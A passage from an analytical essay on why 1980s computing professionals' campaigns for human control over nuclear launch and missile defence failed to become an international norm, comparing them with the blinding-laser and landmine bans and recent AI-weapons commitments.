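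OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the time. It said the contract barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. The strength of that limit therefore depends heavily on department policy, and Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic also had some merit, because elected governments are normally responsible for deciding how to fight, and a rule in one supplier's contract does not bind its competitors. These are also reasons for a legislature to write the rule itself.

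### Links to the campaigns of the 1980s

Lucy Suchman is the clearest personal link between the two campaigns. She was one of the three CPSR members who criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1984, and in May 2018 she, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote an open letter in support of the Google employees. They asked Google to leave Project Maven and to support a treaty against autonomous weapons. They published the letter through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars founded in 2009 that had helped to start the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Suchman's part in both campaigns does not establish that the Google employees had learned their arguments from CPSR.

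The official texts do not link these demands to the computing professionals' earlier campaigns. The UN General Assembly's resolution refers to its 1978 disarmament session and to recent declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain, but not to computing professionals. France, the United Kingdom and the United States attributed their 2022 promise to "long-standing policy". Section 1638 does not mention section 224 or the debates behind it. Burnham cited his recent conversations with the heads of AI companies and with the AI Security Institute, a government body.

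Similar wording is poor evidence of influence. "Positive human actions" in section 1638 resembles the "affirmative human decision" of 1987, but the armed forces have long used "positive control" for measures that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The joint paper of 2022 uses that phrase too. Section 224 and the Pentagon's directive both contain the word "appropriate", but the law applies it to the authority of the person who decides, and the directive to how much judgment people must be able to exercise.

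Later advocates could also have reached the same arguments independently. An engineer who has never read Borning can see an AI system fail unexpectedly and doubt that it should control a missile. Officials had also been saying since before CPSR existed that people made the decisions. Harold Brown, for example, said so in his 1980 memo to President Carter.

The 2021 commission is a more likely immediate source for the American promises. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Its vice-chair, Robert Work, had set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary. The commission recommended that only people should authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and urged the United States to adopt military AI faster. Computing professionals probably helped bring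 the principle into American policy, but those on the commission wanted the Pentagon to use more of their technology.

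## Why the principle did not spread among states in the 1980s

There is no good evidence that any government in the 1980s proposed an international rule requiring that a person decide whether to use weapons. The table compares what the campaigners tried. The last row, on police records, is included for contrast because it covers CPSR's clearest success.

| Target | Type of argument | Audience | Official reply | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
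|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defence, 1969 | Reliability | Senate, public, colleagues | The critics are too pessimistic | Senate approved it; a treaty limited such systems in 1972 | Weak, since the treaty had other causes |
| Computers in tasks that demand wisdom, 1976 | Principle | Colleagues, general readers | None; colleagues disputed the argument | No rule for weapons | None found |
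| Launch on warning, 1982–87 | Reliability | Public, profession, doctors' congresses | People check every warning, and the option deters attack | Government kept the option | None found |
| Launch on warning, Johnson's lawsuits, 1984–88 | Both | Federal courts | Defence policy is not for judges | Courts dismissed both suits | None |
| NATO warning system in West Germany, from 1983 | Reliability, constitutional rights | Constitutional Court | Nobody can assess the danger (the judges) | Court refused the case | None |
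| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1984–85 | Reliability | Profession, public | Faster battles need better computers | DARPA later gave up machine intelligence as a goal | Very weak |
| SDI software, 1985–88 | Reliability | Congress, engineers, public | A looser design makes the software manageable | Budget grew less than Reagan asked; planners took software more seriously | Fair for the design, unclear for the budget |
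| Automatic firing of missile defences, 1987 | Human authority | Congress | A person will decide anyway | Section 224 became law | Circumstantial |
| FBI tracking feature, 1988 | Reliability, privacy | FBI, Congress | FBI dropped the feature | Tracking did not go ahead | Good |

CPSR and its allies were most successful when officials had to give up little. The FBI dropped one feature of a database, the SDI office changed a design that existed only on paper, and the Pentagon accepted a rule that it said it already meant to follow. Nobody gave up a weapon or an option they valued. The campaigners also spoke almost entirely to the legislators, judges, engineers and voters of a single country, except at the doctors' congresses, where Smith and Borning presented their work.

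### How far the norm got

In the norm life cycle that Finnemore and Sikkink describe, the campaigns stopped early in the emergence stage. They had norm entrepreneurs, their own platform in CPSR, and a danger, accidental nuclear war, that people outside the profession could understand, but they lacked the support of states. Norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states adopt them, which in the mid-1980s would have meant 53 of the United Nations' 159 members. By the end of 1987, one state had adopted part of the rule, and only for weapons it had not yet built.

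Many international norms begin as domestic ones, so the principle could have spread from one country's law. The first countries to give women the vote were New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them a great power. Some scholars reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to spread more easily from states that others see as successful. Section 224 was a short, fairly clear sentence in the law of a superpower, but it applied to a kind of weapon that hardly any other country could hope to build, and there is no record of anyone promoting it abroad.

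The campaigners' methods may also have limited their reach. Norm entrepreneurs often break accepted standards on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, broke windows and refused to pay taxes. CPSR relied on respectability, with slide shows, journal articles and careful reading of Pentagon documents. This approach suited a group whose authority came from expertise, and Finn and DuPont note that a trade magazine called it "the most interesting and fastest growing" organisation of its kind in 1984, but it was a poor way to attract the attention of foreign governments.

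### Weaknesses in the arguments

Officials could answer the reliability argument with repairs, and it could lose force as machines improved, but this only partly explains why it failed. NORAD added error checks after the chip failure of 1980, and the Eastport panel responded to David Parnas with a simpler design. The explanation fits launch on warning badly, because officials never promised a warning system that could not fail and accepted some risk of failure for the sake of deterrence. The SDI programme also continued after the Office of Technology Assessment came close to Parnas's view of its software in 1988, so experts could accept the reliability argument without any rule following from it.

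Another weakness, according to Rebecca Slayton's *Speaking as scientists*, was that computing professionals remained divided between theory and practice, while physicists in the Star Wars debate reached a measure of consensus around natural laws. A physicist could calculate what share of the orbiting weapons would be within range of a Soviet launch, and an opponent with the same figures would get the same answer. Software engineers had no accepted formula for the chance that millions of lines of code contained a fatal error. Slayton calls a field's codified knowledge and mathematical rules its "disciplinary repertoire", and software engineering's was limited. A review of her book for the American Physical Society adds her argument that the requirements for such software change with politics and history, so nobody can settle them permanently.

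According to Slayton's essay *Disciplining Technopolitics*, computer experts appealed to common sense. Anyone who had used a computer knew that programs fail the first time. This argument persuaded many people, but the other side could appeal to common sense too. At MIT, for example, Danny Cohen pointed out that the space shuttle flew.

Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk in which Slayton compared the missile defence debates of the 1960s and 1980s. In the 1960s officials could easily dismiss computer specialists as pessimists. By the 1980s the specialists had more status as scientists and sat on more Defense Department panels, and Parnas's resignation from one of them made the front page of the New York Times. A lack of authority was probably not the main obstacle to an international rule, because the critics of 1985 had more of it than those of 1969 but did not come much closer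 to such a rule. A treaty did follow the 1969 protest, though mostly for other reasons.

Better machines could not weaken the argument from principle, but Joseph Weizenbaum never turned it into a rule that a government could sign. This may have limited its spread, since clear, specific norms seem to spread more easily. But vagueness is unlikely to have been decisive, because it was easy to fix, and the clear version that Congress wrote in 1987 did not spread to other countries.

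Scholars also disagree about how much a norm's content matters. Richard Price, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink discuss, argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that states still permit. In his view, their association with poison, which was already prohibited, helped get them banned. The critics of computerised launch had a precedent of their own in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A ban on launch by computer would have been a modest extension of that promise, but none of the main campaigns used the agreement as a starting point.

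### Denial and secrecy

Campaigners often shame governments by pointing to a gap between their words and their actions. In the 1990s the campaign against landmines published lists of governments that supported and opposed a ban. Campaigners in the 1980s had no governments to put on a list of those that let computers launch nuclear missiles, because none admitted to it. Officials said that people made the decision, and on the available evidence this was true, at least formally.

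If this was the main obstacle, campaigners should have done better against agencies that had committed themselves in writing, and sometimes they did. A written plan gave critics something to quote, but it did not force officials to give way. The FBI had a definite plan to track people, and it backed down. DARPA had published its expectations for automated missile defence, and Congress later required a human decision to open fire. But DARPA's plans for the Strategic Computing Initiative were just as public, and the critique of them had no effect that anyone has traced.

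Secrecy hurt campaigners most in court, where they had to prove what the government was doing. Clifford Johnson could not produce the policy he was challenging in 1985, and the West German judges said that nobody could reliably estimate the danger. Secrecy explains much less of the principle's failure to spread outside the courts. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 leaked, official reports gave critics such as Borning plenty of material about the United States.

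Campaigners who wanted an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could describe only the American side in any detail. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, but the Western public learned of it only after the Cold War. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to send the order, so even Perimeter would not have been a clear case of launch by machine.

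### A divided profession

Military funding gave many computer scientists a reason to keep quiet. Parnas wrote in his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote, that at the panel's first meetings he "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone". He added that several early speakers could not hide their delight at the endless technical challenges of an unattainable goal. The ACM's 1984 statement, which Kennedy describes, kept the main professional society out of the dispute over military work.

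Money does not explain all of the division, though. Parnas was a paid consultant to the military, and he resigned. McCarthy and Weizenbaum had a real disagreement about whether machines could understand people, which did not depend on research funding. Computer scientists still disagree about whether perfectly reliable software will ever exist, according to the review for APS.

Some computing professionals did act together. UC Berkeley's computer science division issued its *Statement on Star Wars* in 1985, and AT&T employees circulated a petition the following March. The pledge to refuse SDI money was mainly a physicists' campaign, but John Kogut, a supporter, noted in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that it also drew signatures from computer science departments.

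The physicists are a good test of this explanation. They also depended on government money, yet more than half of the faculty in their leading departments signed the pledge. If a united profession could have stopped SDI, theirs should have come close. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, supporters and opponents agreed in 1986 that the pledge was unlikely to cripple the programme, though critics hoped it would slow the growth of its budget. Unity among computing professionals would therefore probably not have changed what governments did, although division did weaken the profession's voice.

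Who took government jobs may have mattered more over the long run. Professionals can carry a norm into government by working there. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of ecologists who persuaded Mediterranean governments to create agencies to clean up the sea, which like-minded colleagues then staffed. Computer scientists also worked in government agencies, but those who ran DARPA's programmes had come to build the systems that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) opposed. Those who refused military money on principle were unlikely to apply for such jobs. Moshe Vardi, a former editor of the *Communications of the ACM*, later called CPSR's concerns "remarkably prescient" in an opinion piece titled *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, and complained that the people who create technology still "lack a coherent voice".

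### No state and no gatekeeper

The principle may have failed to spread because no government was willing to sponsor it. Section 224 fits this explanation, since it did not spread to other states even though campaigners had won the argument at home. Smith had suggested treaties to slow weapons down so that people would have time to judge, but he was speaking to a congress of doctors, and no foreign ministry publicly took up the idea.

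Political scientist Charli Carpenter studies why campaigners adopt some causes and ignore others. She argues that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch, act as gatekeepers. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, she describes how activists warned about autonomous weapons from 2004 but were virtually ignored by other campaigners until 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, although the weapons had changed little in that time. In the abstract of an earlier article, reprinted in *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* on Duck of Minerva, she estimates that for every weapon banned since the early 1990s, at least one equivalent weapon attracted no campaign.

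E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* lists the features gatekeepers prefer in a problem: an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a credible solution and emotional appeal. Accidental nuclear war had strong emotional appeal, but its victims would be everyone, which made them hard to portray in a campaign and, as Johnson found, gave no basis for a lawsuit. An accident also has no obviously guilty perpetrator. The solution was unclear too, because requiring a person's approval would not help much if that person had only two minutes to decide.

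According to the review, a dramatic event can sometimes push an issue that lacks these advantages onto the agenda. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were such events, but they happened before CPSR existed.

Carpenter's theory needs some caution when applied to the 1980s, because her evidence comes from the campaigning networks that grew up after the Cold War. In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) asked people in these networks how they chose issues. Respondents mentioned five sets of factors, most consistently the nature of the issue and the relations between organisations. Such networks were much less developed in the 1980s, and Human Rights Watch helped to start the landmine campaign only in 1992. Campaigners against computerised weapons still had two possible venues, but they seem to have used neither. The International Committee of the Red Cross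 (ICRC) had been discussing future weapons, including lasers, since the 1970s, and a 1980 United Nations convention on conventional weapons allowed governments to add new protocols.

### The end of the Cold War

The end of the Cold War does not seem to have cut short a norm that was nearing a tipping point, because such a norm should have been gaining sympathetic governments in the years before 1989, and there were almost none. CPSR's leaders still had good reason to think that events had made their campaign out of date, since membership fell by a third as the superpowers made peace.

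Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that great upheavals discredit old ideas and open the way for new ones, so they would expect norms to grow rapidly at the end of the Cold War. The bans on blinding lasers and landmines, adopted in 1995 and 1997, fit that expectation. A campaign for human control of weapons might have done well in those years, when the superpowers had less reason to fear a surprise attack and diplomats had time for smaller problems, but by then CPSR was working on privacy and the Internet.

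The campaigners had little time, as CPSR had existed for only eight years when the Berlin Wall fell. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, but the landmine campaign went from launch to treaty in five. The timing explains why CPSR stopped pressing the issue better than it explains why no state had taken it up.

### What deterrence rewarded

Governments tend to accept limits on weapons they do not expect to need. In 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when nobody could aim from a balloon. By 1907 aircraft looked promising, and France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress with them, opposed renewing the ban. If military value also drove decisions in the 1980s, we would expect officials to have resisted the campaigners most where a rule would have taken away the most useful military capabilities.

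The record fits this explanation better than the others. Officials would not renounce launch on warning, because they believed that an enemy's uncertainty about it helped to prevent an attack, but they accepted section 224, because General Abrahamson expected a human decision to hamper the defence very little. Vagueness also helped deterrence, since publishing exact rules about who or what would order a launch would have shown an enemy how to get round them.

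A promise never to launch on warning would have weakened deterrence far more than a promise that a person would always give the order. The United States could have made the second promise and kept its deterrent, because a president who can fire within minutes is frightening enough. However, a government that fears an attack would kill its leaders first may want its enemy to believe that its missiles would be launched anyway. This is the logic behind the Soviet Perimeter system, and a reason to stay vague even about whether a machine could give the order. For the most part, deterrence explains why states refused to rule out launch on warning, but not why nobody asked them to sign a rule requiring a human order.

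It also has little bearing on DARPA's land vehicle and other conventional weapons. The simplest reason there was no rule about those in the 1980s was that they did not work.

### Doctors, lasers and landmines

Doctors who campaigned against nuclear weapons had much of what the computing professionals lacked. American and Soviet physicians founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. They spoke about burns and radiation, where their expertise was accepted, and they had a natural route into the United Nations through the World Health Organization. In 1993 the organization asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court declined its request, but in 1996 it gave the General Assembly an opinion on the question. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the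 law of war, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

The comparison is rough because the doctors wanted much more than a rule about computers. But they belonged to a respected profession, had members on both sides and a simple message, and eventually had the help of many governments, and the nuclear powers still kept their weapons. A better platform alone would not have won CPSR the demands that required governments to give up more.

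The ban on blinding lasers shows that a campaign may succeed without a large movement. The weapons barely existed, so there were no photographs of victims. Early efforts met "general indifference", according to the ICRC's law and policy blog, and many governments thought the idea was science fiction. But Sweden and Switzerland took up the cause in 1986. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and compared the injury to the blindness that gas caused in the First World War. Early in 1995, advertisements appeared for two lasers that could be used against people, which made the threat harder to dismiss. The US Defense Department then reversed its position and cancelled its own research. That October, governments banned the weapons in a protocol to the 1980 convention.

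The protocol was also narrow. It prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and left armies free to use lasers for finding ranges and guiding bombs. According to Human Rights Watch, one concern behind the ban was to protect legitimate technology. A rule about nuclear launch could have drawn a similar line, banning computers that trigger a launch while permitting those that inform or recommend. Campaigners in the 1980s were also warning of a danger that had not yet happened, and they had better evidence that it might, but no state championed their cause as Sweden did the laser ban.

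Landmines were a harder case, because armies used them and thought them useful. Campaigners answered with evidence that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. More than a thousand organisations backed the campaign, and Canada offered to lead negotiations outside the United Nations, where no single country could block a result. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States refused to sign. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that such norms can spread partly because great powers oppose them.

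Opponents of computerised launch could not rely on a treaty without the major powers, as opponents of landmines could. A country that gives up landmines protects its own farmers and its neighbours' even if Russia keeps its own mines. In the 1980s only a handful of countries could launch a nuclear missile. These were critical states in the strictest sense, because a treaty without them would have protected nobody.

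Both successful bans had a sponsoring government and a place to negotiate, and the campaigns of the 1980s had neither. But the doctors' experience suggests that these conditions are not enough, as do the talks on autonomous weapons since 2014, which have had both but have not yet produced a treaty. The decisive obstacle to ending launch on warning was probably the value that nuclear powers placed on the option. The smaller demand, that a person must give the order, probably failed for lack of a sponsor. Like the laser ban, it would have asked governments to renounce something they said they did not want.

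### Did the norm already exist?

The armed forces of the nuclear powers arguably already held the principle, in which case it did not fail to spread. American officers could not use nuclear weapons without the president's authority, and officials from Harold Brown to General Abrahamson had given assurances that people made the decisions. In court, the government's lawyer did not defend letting a computer decide to launch. Soviet designers kept officers in the Perimeter system, although the Soviet Union had more reason than anyone to fear losing its leaders.

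The theory of norms gives this view some support. These officials were justifying themselves, which is one sign of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that a fully internalised norm is hard to see, because people obey it without discussion. On this reading, nobody in the 1980s proposed a treaty against letting computers start a nuclear war because the norm was so strong that governments took it for granted, as they did the norm against letting lieutenants start one.

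Norms can also begin without campaigners. Bode and Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that the gradual automation of weapons already affects the international order governing the use of force, while public debate focuses on imaginary robots. If ordinary military practice can shape standards in this way, engineers and officers may have settled which decisions people should make long before CPSR raised the question. A model built around persuasion and tipping points would not account for this. It also fits poorly with a norm that concerned only five or six governments, too few for much of a cascade.

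Much of this is persuasive, but the evidence also fits a different norm, that only the president may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The rules on launch authority existed mainly to stop officers from using the weapons without permission. In normal times, this also kept machines from making the decision. But if a president orders in advance that missiles be launched on a certain signal, the order respects the president's authority while leaving the final judgment to a computer.

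People discussed such arrangements without treating them as unthinkable. The Office of Technology Assessment calmly listed automatic responses as a possibility, and Richard Garwin proposed a response that planners would fix in advance. If a norm against such arrangements had been internalised, it probably would not have needed an act of Congress.

American officials shared a settled expectation that a person would order nuclear retaliation, and Soviet practice seems to have been similar. But for missile defence, where there was less time and a mistake seemed less terrible, whether a person would give the order remained an open question until 1987. In both cases, expecting a person to decide did not mean requiring that the person have time to think or information independent of the computer, the two things Smith and Borning cared about most.

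No nuclear power accepted the stronger demand, so "failure to cascade" fairly describes what happened to it. The phrase does not fit the weaker demand, because the nuclear powers already did roughly what the campaigners wanted but had not publicly promised to continue. When several of them made such promises in the 2020s, none announced that it had to change its forces to comply.
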